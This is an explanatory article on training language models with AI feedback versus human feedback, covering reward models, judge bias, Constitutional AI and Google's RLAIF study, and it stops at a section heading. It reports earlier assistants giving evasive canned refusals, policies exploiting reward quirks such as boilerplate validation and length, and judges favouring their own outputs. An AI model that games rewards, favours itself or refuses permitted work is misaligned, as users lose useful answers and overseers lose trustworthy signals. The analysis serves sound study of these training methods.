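# AI feedback from models trained on human feedback: what their agreement shows

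## Why agreement between AI and human feedback is hard to interpret

After its initial training on a large amount of text, a large language model can continue a passage but is not very good at answering questions. Developers then post-train it, and much of this post-training uses preferences. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce more responses like the one picked. The judge was originally a person but is now often another language model, mainly because AI feedback is cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, puts the price of one human comparison at about a dollar or more and that of one AI comparison at less than a cent.

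In some studies, models trained on AI feedback have performed about as well as models trained on human feedback. This may be because the labelling model judges well. But that model has usually been trained on human preferences itself, so it may only be reproducing what earlier labellers taught it. Or it may have biases of its own that the evaluators happened to share.

### Learning from human comparisons

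Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate good example answers. Next they ask people to compare responses and use those comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict what people would pick. Finally they train the language model to produce responses that get high scores.

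Human feedback takes the form of comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write the ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a dataset called PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that this may have changed and is worth checking. The user prefers the second. The label records that choice but not the reason, which could have been the right name or the longer, more careful-sounding reply. Much of the difficulty with AI feedback comes from this ambiguity.

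To turn choices into scores, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write R(r) for the reward of response r. Then

P(r₁ preferred to r₂) = σ(R(r₁) − R(r₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)) over all the pairs. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing, and comparisons never fix an absolute scale.

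In the last step the model in training, called the policy, generates responses and an algorithm pushes it towards

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from the ones it started with, and τ sets how much that drift costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can wander off to repetitive or padded text that scores well and that people dislike. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write out the exact solution: the ideal policy takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by e^(R/τ) and rescales. So training multiplies up whatever earns reward, for whatever reason it earns it.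 (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy straight to the comparisons with no separate reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption it aims at the same target.)

### What AI feedback replaces

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human preference labels in this procedure with labels from a feedback model. The model receives the prompt, the two responses and some instructions on what counts as better, then chooses one response. Swapping the order of the responses can change its choice, a problem that *HRLAIF* (2024) and others try to remove before using the labels. The reward fitting and the reinforcement learning are unchanged. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, an AI proxy replaces the human probability of preferring r₁ to r₂. People may still have written the example answers for the first step.

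Distinguishing three roles makes agreement easier to interpret. The feedback model supplies the preferences for training, the policy learns from them, and the evaluator, a person or a model, compares the trained policies. The evaluator usually reads the policies' answers to the same prompts and chooses between them. A model used as an evaluator is called a judge. Labelling and evaluating are the same activity at different stages, so "judge" in the arithmetic below covers a model doing either. A research team can use one model, or closely related models, in all three roles, and agreement can then mean very little.

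### Three claims that people often run together

AI feedback can inherit human preferences from the feedback model's own training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that human evaluators liked the two kinds of policy equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue, and it calls RLAIF an alternative that "does not depend on human annotation". That is a fair description of the new labels, since people didn't compare those responses. But if the feedback model went through RLHF earlier, human comparisons shaped its choices, and the new labels are only free of new human annotation.

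A feedback model is meant to learn from people what people want, so its agreement with human feedback isn't independent confirmation, because its judgments partly derive from human ones. It also inherits the earlier labellers' mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives a plausible example from HH-RLHF, an early and widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot replies. According to one grading model, the reply people preferred was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs, and the reply they rejected was the more validating one in 24.9%. Two other graders found gaps of 7 and 9 points instead of 11. The graders were themselves language models, which is a limitation here, and they agreed with each other only moderately, but all three found a gap in the same direction. The labels can't show whether people want that much validation or merely click on it, but a model trained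 on them would pick up the preference in either case.

A judge may also have preferences of its own, favouring things that people don't care for and that no labeller taught it to favour, perhaps because a response resembles what the judge would have written. Lambert cites work in which models favoured their own responses over other models', although how to measure the strength of this effect is contested. A base model could have leanings of this kind, and it could not have inherited them from preference labels because it has had no preference training.

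A small bias may also grow over repeated rounds of training, when one round's output trains the next round's judge. Whether it grows depends on how much bias each round passes on or adds. Because this takes at least two rounds, comparing a single RLAIF run with a single RLHF run provides no evidence about it.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Replacing the feedback model with one from another developer should remove much of the own preference, but it would leave inheritance about the same if both developers trained on similar comparisons from similar people. It would not specifically address repetition.

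A rival explanation, which needs none of the three, is that many of RLAIF's gains may come simply from a feedback model much stronger than the policy. Patel (2025) relays this criticism from Sharma and colleagues in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, imitating the stronger model's answers could beat the full RLAIF procedure.

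### A judge's score in three parts

For the rest it is convenient to write a judge's score for a response r as a sum:

S(r) = Q(r) + c(r) + b(r).

Q is what people want. The term c is whatever else preference-trained models share, and b is specific to this judge. Inherited mistakes belong in c. Self-preference belongs mostly in b, but related models may share some of it, and that part belongs in c. Repetition changes c and b from round to round.

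If this score replaces the reward in the solution above, the multiplier e^(S/τ) becomes e^(Q/τ) × e^(c/τ) × e^(b/τ). An extra point of c therefore raises a response's odds as much as an extra point of Q. When τ is 0.5, either one multiplies the response's odds relative to an otherwise equal response by e², or about 7.4.

Now compare two judges, A and B, on the same response. Subtracting their scores gives

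S_A(r) − S_B(r) = b_A(r) − b_B(r).

Q and c both cancel when judges' scores are compared. Comparing more judges of the same kind reveals more of the b's but cannot separate Q from c, because adding any amount to Q and subtracting it from c leaves every score unchanged. Ten judges who agree perfectly could all be right about what people want, or could all share the same bias.

Checking the judge against human labels helps, but less than one would hope. When the judge compares two responses, its choice depends only on which has the higher total of Q, c and b. If c usually favours the same response as Q, the judge chooses correctly most of the time, whether or not Q affects its choice. And if the people checking the judge share the earlier labellers' biases, they mistake part of c for Q.

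*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same decomposition. It treats the scores from a panel of judges as the result of a hidden true quality and hidden confounders, such as a preference for length, that affect several judges at once. It can recover more than the subtraction above because it lets each factor affect different judges by different amounts, and those differences leave a pattern in the scores. But the pattern doesn't show which factor is quality. For continuous scores, the default rule assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. When that looks doubtful, the fallbacks include using a small set of human-rated examples. The rule seems to work well in practice, with errors up to 26.8% lower than those of existing ways of pooling judges, across 12 public benchmarks. But it would fail if the strongest factor the judges share were a bias, which is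 the case at issue here. The proof for continuous scores also requires the hidden factors to be independent or nearly so, and a style that usually accompanies good answers is not independent of quality.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, write that agreement alone is "not identifiable with respect to independence". Models may agree because each reasoned its way to the answer, because they saw the same test questions in training, or because they share a training pipeline. The researchers therefore look at errors, since independent models will still converge on right answers but should make mostly different mistakes. Two models that each miss 10% of the easy questions should both miss about 1% of them if their errors are unrelated, and a much higher figure suggests a common cause. Across 18 models from six families,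 they found significant excesses of shared errors, which correlated at about 0.5 with judges endorsing too many wrong answers. These tests used questions with an answer key, which preferences lack. The nearest equivalent is a pair of responses in which people clearly prefer one and the suspected bias favours the other.

### Two judges with the same 80%

Suppose we know which response people prefer in each of 1,000 pairs. In 800 pairs, the preferred response has a certain style, such as being long and confident. In the other 200, the rejected response has that style. Judge A picks the preferred response 80% of the time in both groups. Judge B always picks the response with the style, regardless of what people prefer, so it also agrees with people on 80% of the pairs.

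| Choices that match people's | Style and preference coincide (800 pairs) | Style and preference conflict (200 pairs) | All 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Judge B | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Both judges have a labeller agreement of 80%, which is a realistic figure. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 matched people's choices over 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, which is roughly how often people matched each other. A judge could get any number of the 200 conflicts right, from none to all, and still reach 80% by making up the rest among the other 800, so the overall figure doesn't limit how many conflicts it gets right, which is the number that matters.

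Training a reward model on the labels reveals the difference. The reward model here has two features, one for what people want, with weight α, and one for the style, with weight β. The response people prefer therefore scores higher by α + β when the two features coincide and by α − β when they conflict. A's labels favour people's choice by four to one in both groups, so the Bradley-Terry formula requires a lead of ln 4, about 1.39, in both, which gives α = 1.39 and β = 0. The fitted reward model ranks all 1,000 pairs as people do, although a fifth of its training labels were wrong. B's labels require a large positive lead in one group and a large negative lead in the other, so the fit puts all the weight on β, and more labels from B only reinforce this result.

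Real reward models don't have two clean features, and real judges sit somewhere between A and B, but training a policy would go much the same way. A policy trained on B's labels produces more of the style, even where it doesn't help, so conflicts become more common than one in five. If they reach half of all pairs, A still scores 80% but B drops to 50%. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that accuracy on held-out comparisons is measured on the old mix of responses, which optimisation then changes. If the final evaluator is a second judge like B, nobody will notice the drop, because that judge prefers the same style.

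B's preference for the style is easy to detect if one already suspects it. A random 50 of the pairs would contain about ten conflicts, of which A gets about eight right and B none, but there is no way to tell which ten to look at without first suspecting the style. Splitting the figures by type of prompt is a cruder version of the same check, and *HRLAIF* found AI labels strongly consistent with human preference on some categories of prompt and notably deficient on others. Even if B gets all ten conflicts wrong, its preference for the style could be its own (b) or common to every model trained on similar preferences (c). Telling these apart would require testing other judges with different training histories on the same ten pairs.

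### Low noise, high bias

Both judges contradict people on 200 pairs. A's mistakes occur at the same rate in both groups, 160 among the 800 and 40 among the 200, while B's are all in one group. A common description of AI feedback draws on this contrast. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". He adds that AI labels are easier to start with but can have unintended effects on the model that run systematically through the data. Patel uses the same phrases in a table comparing RLHF with RLAIF and names bias amplification as a key concern. Neither Lambert nor Patel gives a measurement to support the description.

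Srivastava and Aggarwal come closest to stating the whole concern in print. They model a human score as the true reward plus random error that averages zero, and an AI score as the true reward plus a bias δ that depends on the response, such as a preference for length or confidence. Collecting four times as many labels halves the random error in human feedback but does not reduce δ in AI feedback, and the training algorithm cannot separate δ from the true reward. They add that a flawed evaluator's faults may pass to the models it supervises and grow stronger over successive training cycles.

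The formula includes bias that the policy inherits from the feedback model. It leaves out bias that the feedback model inherits from earlier human labellers, because it treats human error as pure noise, with nothing systematic to inherit. The lean towards validating responses in HH-RLHF suggests that this assumption is too generous. If human labels are systematically biased, some of δ may be human bias that the feedback model inherited.

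The same assumption limits the available corrections. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) treats AI labels as biased observations of human preference and notes that mixing a few human labels into a large AI-labelled set does not generally remove the bias. Fifty human labels would have little effect among a thousand from judge B. The paper's method uses pairs with both kinds of label to estimate how much the AI labels distort the training objective, then subtracts that distortion. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu et al., 2026) tunes the strength of such a correction during training, because an estimate from very few human labels is unstable. Either method should catch judge B's bias. But both correct only differences between AI and human labels, so they would miss a bias that the feedback model learned from the same sort of labellers.

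## Constitutional AI: a pretrained and an RLHF-trained feedback model in one study

The term "RL from AI feedback" comes from *Constitutional AI*, a December 2022 paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a chatbot to avoid harm without asking people which responses were harmful. Instead, a model judged the responses using a short list of written principles that the researchers called a constitution. The feedback model was a base model in some runs and had been through RLHF in others, which is close to the comparison needed to tell inherited preferences from good judgment.

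The researchers had trained their earlier assistant on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It often refused to discuss anything controversial, and after one objectionable question it could give canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful prompts. They intended the new assistant to engage with such prompts and explain its objections.

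### The pipeline

Training starts with a helpful-only model. Anthropic had trained it with ordinary RLHF using only comparisons of helpfulness, so it will also help with harmful requests. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model wrote the rest. The helpful model answers each prompt, criticises its own answer and rewrites it. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model calls this an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and in its revision it advises against the idea.

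The model critiques and revises its response four times per prompt, each time with an instruction drawn at random from a set of 16. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they skipped the critique and revised directly.

The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions and, to keep it useful, on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. This revision-trained model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model read the conversation, one principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and chose between them. This step also used 16 principles, again drawn at random. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

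Each label was a probability. If the feedback model gave A a 70% probability, the reward model was trained to predict that A would win 70% of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry formula means scoring A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This worked much better than rounding every label to 0 or 1, which treats a slight preference as a certainty.

The researchers then trained one reward model on the 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning started from the revision-trained model and otherwise followed the RLHF procedure.

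### Where RLHF enters

The reward model learned directly from human helpfulness labels, though nobody labelled harm for this training. An RLHF-trained model also wrote the revisions that the revision-trained model imitated. The revision-trained model then wrote both responses in every pair, so even a feedback model with no preference training was choosing between options that RLHF had shaped. The researchers also wrote the principles, along with a few worked examples that the feedback model read before each question.

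In the main runs, a base model did the labelling. In other runs, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing (chain of thought), and the researchers used the helpful RLHF model for these because it was better at written reasoning. The human labels used to train that model covered only helpfulness, so it had no harm labels from which to learn earlier labellers' mistakes about harm. It could still have learned to favour a certain tone or length, or reassurance, and applied that preference when judging harm.

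### Too many changes at once

Crowdworkers rated the policy from the chain-of-thought runs as slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the policy from the main runs. These differences may not be due to the feedback model's RLHF training, because several other things changed too.

| | Main runs | Chain-of-thought runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback model | Base model | Helpful model trained with RLHF |
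| Reasoning before the choice | None | Written out step by step |
| Prompt format | Multiple-choice question to complete | Conversation with an assistant |
| Worked examples | Conversation, principle and responses | The same, plus hand-written reasoning |
| Probability used as the label | As the model gave it | Clamped to between 40% and 60% |

The feedback model's written reasoning usually ends by naming an option, and the model then gives that option a probability close to 1. Policies trained on such labels produced more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to 20–80% improved results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% improved results further.

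A label of 99% trains the reward model toward a lead of ln 99, about 4.6. Clamping the label reduces that target to ln 1.5, about 0.4. With τ at 0.5, as in the earlier example, a lead of 4.6 multiplies a response's odds by about 9,800, and a lead of 0.4 multiplies them by about 2.25. Real reward models average over many pairs, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but the clamp clearly weakens the feedback model's preferences, whether sound or biased.

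So the two policies may have come out similar because RLHF hardly changed the labels, or because it changed them a good deal and the clamp then hid most of the change. Training a policy on labels from the RLHF-trained model without reasoning or clamping, or from the base model with both, would have helped to show which, but Bai and colleagues report neither. Later work compares base and post-trained judges more cleanly.

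The feedback model in the main runs was a base model, so it could not have learned its judgments from preference labellers. Reinforcement learning on its labels still made the policy significantly more harmless than the revision-trained model it started from. Most of this improvement probably came from the base model's labels. The human labels also used in training are an unlikely cause, because they covered helpfulness, and training on helpfulness alone made models more harmful by making them more willing to assist with dangerous requests.

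This is fairly good evidence that a feedback model doesn't need RLHF to give useful labels about harm, at least on prompts written to provoke harmful responses. A base model may still be repeating human opinions about right and wrong, since its pretraining text is full of them, but it didn't learn them from preference labels.

### Testing the feedback models

Before training anything on AI labels, the researchers tested how well models could pick the better of two responses. They used 438 pairs and set the correct answers themselves. 221 pairs came from earlier Anthropic work, and models already got well over 90% of those right. The researchers wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms, including some where the evasive reply is the wrong answer.

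Language models answered each pair as a multiple-choice question. For comparison, a reward model fitted to several hundred thousand human preference labels scored both responses, and the one it scored higher counted as its answer. Chain of thought improved the larger language models significantly, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved them a little more. Bai and colleagues described the results as "becoming competitive" with the reward model and expected models larger than their largest, at 52 billion parameters, to match it.

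The reward model was probably at a disadvantage on some of the new questions, which penalise evasion, because its human labels came from the period when crowdworkers rewarded evasion. The same research team also wrote both the answer key and the principles, so a high score means that a model can apply this team's idea of a good response. Developers need that ability in a feedback model, but it is narrower than knowing what people prefer.

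The base model's probabilities were also reasonably well calibrated on these questions, so choices it made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. But judge B, which always picks the confident style, could be well calibrated too. If it put 80% on whichever response had the style, it would be right in 800 of the 1,000 pairs, which is perfect calibration, and it would still get every conflict wrong.

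### A change of instructions between labelling and evaluation

Crowdworkers evaluated the finished policies by holding conversations in which two models each offered a response at every turn, and picking one of the two. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots, then converted them to Elo ratings, in which only the differences between ratings are meaningful. At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained with RLHF, and they were almost never evasive.

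Humans evaluated the policies, which rules out the possibility that a related model graded them and favoured responses like its own. But the researchers had told these evaluators to prefer the less evasive response when two responses were similarly harmless. The RLHF model in the comparison learned from older human labels, for which Anthropic had asked only for the more harmless response, and a flat refusal does very well by that standard. The researchers already wanted less evasion when they wrote the principles used to train the AI-trained policy, and several of those principles warn against preachy or over-reactive responses.

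The effect shows up late in training, when the harmlessness rating of the RLHF model trained on both kinds of label went down. Its harmfulness seems to have gone down too, according to a separate model that Bai and colleagues had fitted to people's 0-to-4 ratings of harm and applied to 64 test prompts. They warn that those scores may not be well calibrated, but if the scores are roughly right, evaluators were marking the model down while it became less harmful. The researchers suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive. They also compared samples by eye and found their chain-of-thought policy "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive" than the RLHF models.

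The evaluators also worked through a different platform, Surge AI, while most of the older labels came from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk. The RLHF policies started reinforcement learning from a base model, and the AI-trained policies started from the revision-trained model, which had already learned to respond without evading.

For these reasons, the result is little evidence about whether a model judges harm better than people do. New labels that followed the current specification beat old labels that followed a different one, and people relabelling the same pairs under the new instruction might have done just as well. AI feedback does have the advantage that the specification can be changed easily, which is one of the reasons the researchers gave for developing the method. A later Google study compares RLAIF with RLHF more directly.

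### Stock phrases in over-trained models

When training went on too long, some policies became too harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. Others added boilerplate to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model explained at length why they are not, then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were.

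A sentence like this fits almost any conversation, so a small reward for it applies everywhere. Suppose the reward model gives a reply an extra 0.2 points for containing it. With a weak penalty on drift, say τ = 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of such a reply by e⁴, or about 55. A slight preference from labellers, human or model, is therefore enough if training optimizes for it long enough.

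It is much harder to say whose preference it was. One revision instruction calls for the sort of reply a caring friend or therapist would give, so the policy could have learned the phrase before any comparisons were made. The feedback model may have favoured it because some principles call for friendly or cordial responses, or because the model already leaned towards warmth. The preference may also have come from the human helpfulness labels, since HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected for its earlier assistants, leans towards validating replies. Or perhaps neither the feedback model nor the human labellers preferred the phrase, and the reward model had only learned that soothing language tends to accompany good answers.

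Using a base model as the feedback model would not settle this, because the human helpfulness labels went into the same reward model. Showing each labeller the same reply with and without the phrase would have been a first step. The researchers instead rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory responses, and behaviour seemed to improve. That suggests the feedback model's labels caused some of the harshness, but the improvement was judged qualitatively, and the change doesn't separate the model's own biases from how it interpreted the instructions.

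### What Anthropic publishes about its current models

Anthropic has used versions of Constitutional AI on Claude since 2023. Its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) both list RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the post-training techniques. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons. Anthropic wrote that Claude itself uses this constitution to make training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can be used to train future versions.

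Where Anthropic uses such rankings as preferences, the feedback model is a finished Claude model, whereas the main 2022 runs used a base model. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that model was trained with both human and AI feedback, and biases from either could pass to the next version.

The more recent documents are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training with synthetic data from other models and with crowd workers who select preferred responses, but the description doesn't mention AI feedback by name. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says post-training for the Claude 5.5 models aims at the values in the constitution, and names neither RLHF nor RLAIF. Anthropic may well still use both, but these descriptions don't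 show what share of the preferences comes from models, or which Claude model supplies them.

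## The Google comparison of RLAIF with RLHF

The best-known finding that AI feedback matches human feedback came from feedback models that had not been through RLHF, and people judged the results. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used versions of PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, that were "instruction-tuned but not previously trained with RL". Instruction tuning, the first step of RLHF, trains a model to imitate example answers. The final version, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, appeared in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

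This rules out the strongest form of the worry, in which a feedback model repeats preferences from its own RLHF and a similarly trained judge rates the result highly, but weaker forms remain. The feedback model may still have picked up human preferences from the example answers, and the evaluators may have favored longer responses. All the models also came from one family, although that matters less when people judge the results.

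### Same pairs, different labels

In Constitutional AI, the policies trained on AI and human feedback differed in many ways. Lee and colleagues kept nearly everything except the labels the same. They had PaLM 2 compare response pairs that people had already compared. Then they fitted a reward model to each set of labels and trained a policy against each reward model.

The comparison covered three tasks. The first was summarising Reddit posts, with about 92,000 comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study of RLHF. The other two were helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, each with over 40,000 training comparisons from HH-RLHF. The conference slides for *RLAIF vs. RLHF* list PaLM 2 Large as the main feedback model and PaLM 2 Extra-Small as both the reward model and the policy.

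For each pair, the researchers recorded the probabilities the feedback model gave to the answers "1" and "2", then swapped the order, asked again and averaged the two results. The order affected some of the models' choices. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always the second.

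The penalty on drift was equivalent to a τ of about 0.053, roughly as weak as in the stock-phrase example, so training could amplify small quirks in the reward. Policies of both kinds often ended their summaries with stray full stops or spaces, which the researchers removed before anyone rated the summaries. Because both kinds did this, the most likely source is the reward models rather than the preferences of either set of labellers.

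For summaries and helpfulness, the evaluators ranked the policies' responses from best to worst, without ties. For harmlessness, they marked each response separately as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe. The comparisons include a baseline, the model before reinforcement learning.

A language model had a small part in the evaluation. For each policy, the researchers picked four promising snapshots from training, used an off-the-shelf model to estimate how often each beat the baseline, and read roughly a dozen examples themselves before choosing one snapshot. They did the same for the RLHF policies, so this doesn't obviously favour RLAIF, but it may have made the two look more alike because a model's judgments helped select both.

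### What the evaluators preferred

| Human evaluation | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF over baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF over baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF over baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF over baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF over RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
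| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: baseline | 64% | 64% |

AI and human feedback worked about equally well for summaries and helpfulness. With AI feedback, 12% of responses were harmful, compared with 24% for RLHF, a statistically significant difference. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the feedback model only reproduced the human labels.

But the harmlessness measure doesn't account for usefulness, so a policy that refused everything would score 100%. The labelling prompt, which told the AI to pick the more harmful response, may have encouraged evasion. In one of its two worked examples, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the less harmful reply is a vague "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?" The human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who answered a different question from Google's evaluators. As with Constitutional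 AI, some of RLAIF's advantage may come from the AI labels following a specification closer to the final test.

Length explains much of the improvement on summaries. The RLAIF and RLHF summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. RLAIF's win rate against the baseline fell from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. The researchers call the method imperfect, and it may remove too much, since a longer summary can win by covering more of the post. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLAIF nor RLHF improved meaningfully on the baseline after the correction.

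Adjusting for length hardly changes how RLAIF compares with RLHF, because their summaries were almost equally long. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. So a reward model fitted to human labels can reward length more than people do. Lee and colleagues' human-feedback reward model learned from the same dataset and may also have over-rewarded length. But the RLAIF summaries were about as long without those labels. A bias toward length may well belong in c, the part of the score that models share, and here the feedback model had it without any RLHF.

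### How close to equal is 50%?

Lee and colleagues report that the 50% and 52% head-to-head results don't differ significantly from an even split. The policies may still have differed in quality, and how large a difference the results can rule out depends on the number of ratings.

In total, the researchers collected ratings for about 2,000 prompts, with three raters for each. These covered at least six sets of policies, so a single comparison probably used a few hundred prompts. Take 300 prompts, which gives 900 ratings. If the ratings were independent, the 95% margin around a 50% result would be

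1.96 × √(0.25/900) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

The 900 ratings aren't independent, because people rating the same responses tend to agree. Agreement between the study's raters, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.6 and 0.7, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5 between two raters' rankings. With a correlation of ρ, three ratings count as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones, or about 1.5. The 900 ratings then count as 450, and the margin of error grows to 4.6 points. With 500 prompts, it would be 3.6 points.

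A 50% result rules out a true preference stronger than roughly 55 to 45 in either direction. That is useful evidence about average quality but weak evidence against a bias that matters only occasionally. If people preferred the RLHF response 70% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and were evenly split on the rest, RLAIF's overall win rate would be 48%, a difference this study probably could not have detected.

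The margin also doesn't account for differences between training runs or between evaluation sessions. The researchers evaluated what seems to be the same RLAIF summary recipe twice, and it beat the baseline 71% of the time in one comparison and 67% in the other. RLHF won 73% and 74% of the time, or 61% and 67% after adjusting for length. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the study therefore deserve some caution.

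Two policies can also tie while making different kinds of mistakes. Reading the summaries, Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF policy seemed more likely to make things up, for example giving the writer's age as 20 when the post didn't mention it. The RLAIF policy was sometimes less coherent or grammatical. They didn't count these cases, and the pattern shouldn't be relied on too much, because in one of their own examples the RLAIF summary also gets a fact wrong. A teenager bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr, and the summary gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr.

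If the pattern is real, training on AI labels gave the policy somewhat different priorities than training on human labels did, and evaluators happened to value the two sets of priorities about equally. That would fit poorly with the idea that the feedback model merely copied human preferences.

### Whether 78% agreement matches human agreement

PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of the summary pairs used to test it. Lee and colleagues report this alongside an estimate that people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that the model is at least as reliable as a person.

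People had recorded their choices on a 9-point scale, from strongly preferring one summary to strongly preferring the other. For the 78% figure, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs rated 1, 2, 8 or 9, where the labeller was confident. Stiennon and colleagues calculated the human figures from pairs at every confidence level, dropping only those where someone had no preference. Their pairs were also fairly hard, since one small model had written both summaries. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of these pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

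A fairer comparison would use human agreement on confident choices. Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each labeller, above which they expected that labeller to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. These thresholds differ from Lee and colleagues' filter, so 80% is only a guide, but it suggests that the model's agreement was slightly below human agreement on such pairs.

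Even a perfect predictor of what most people prefer would fall short of 100%, because individual labels are noisy. In OpenAI's training data, two labellers agreed on 72% of comparisons. Suppose each labeller independently picks the majority's choice with the same probability p on every pair. Then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72,

which gives p ≈ 0.83. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a single person's label 83% of the time. On confident pairs the ceiling should be higher, so PaLM 2 Large's 78% leaves more room for real disagreement than the comparison with 73–77% suggests.

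### Better agreement did not reliably give better policies

The researchers also varied the feedback model and its instructions. The detailed prompt in the table below included a definition of a good summary and an instruction to reason before choosing. The basic prompt contained only the question of which summary was better. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out human comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly.

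| Feedback model and prompt | Labeller agreement | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate over baseline | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, detailed | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% (67% in a second comparison) | 59% (63%) |
| Large, basic | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Extra-Small, detailed | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

Replacing the large feedback model with the smallest one lowered agreement by 15 points but win rate by only 3 points (p = 0.07). If that test treated all the ratings as independent, allowing for agreement between raters would raise the p-value to around 0.2. After adjusting for length, there was no difference.

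Changing the prompt, on the other hand, altered agreement by less than 2 points, yet people who compared the two policies directly preferred the one from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. This preference is statistically significant, but adjusting for length reduces it to 55%, and the comparison involved only one policy per prompt. Lee and colleagues take the result as a sign that small gains in agreement may noticeably improve the policy.

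Both results are hard to fit to a rule that more agreement means better policies. Reward-model accuracy doesn't explain them either, since the basic prompt gave the more accurate reward model but the worse policy. The reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than both of the others, at 79.3%, but its policy only tied with RLAIF.

The kind of mistake may matter more than the number. Many of the smallest model's mistakes probably came from its strong preference for whichever summary was second. Averaging over both orders cancels much of this, and what remains should have little to do with the summaries themselves. That makes the small model more like judge A, whose errors are evenly spread, than like judge B. Changing the prompt can instead push many labels in the same direction, which changes what the policy learns even if the number of mistakes stays about the same. This is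 a guess, because the study doesn't sort the labelling mistakes by cause.

### Feedback from a model no stronger than the policy

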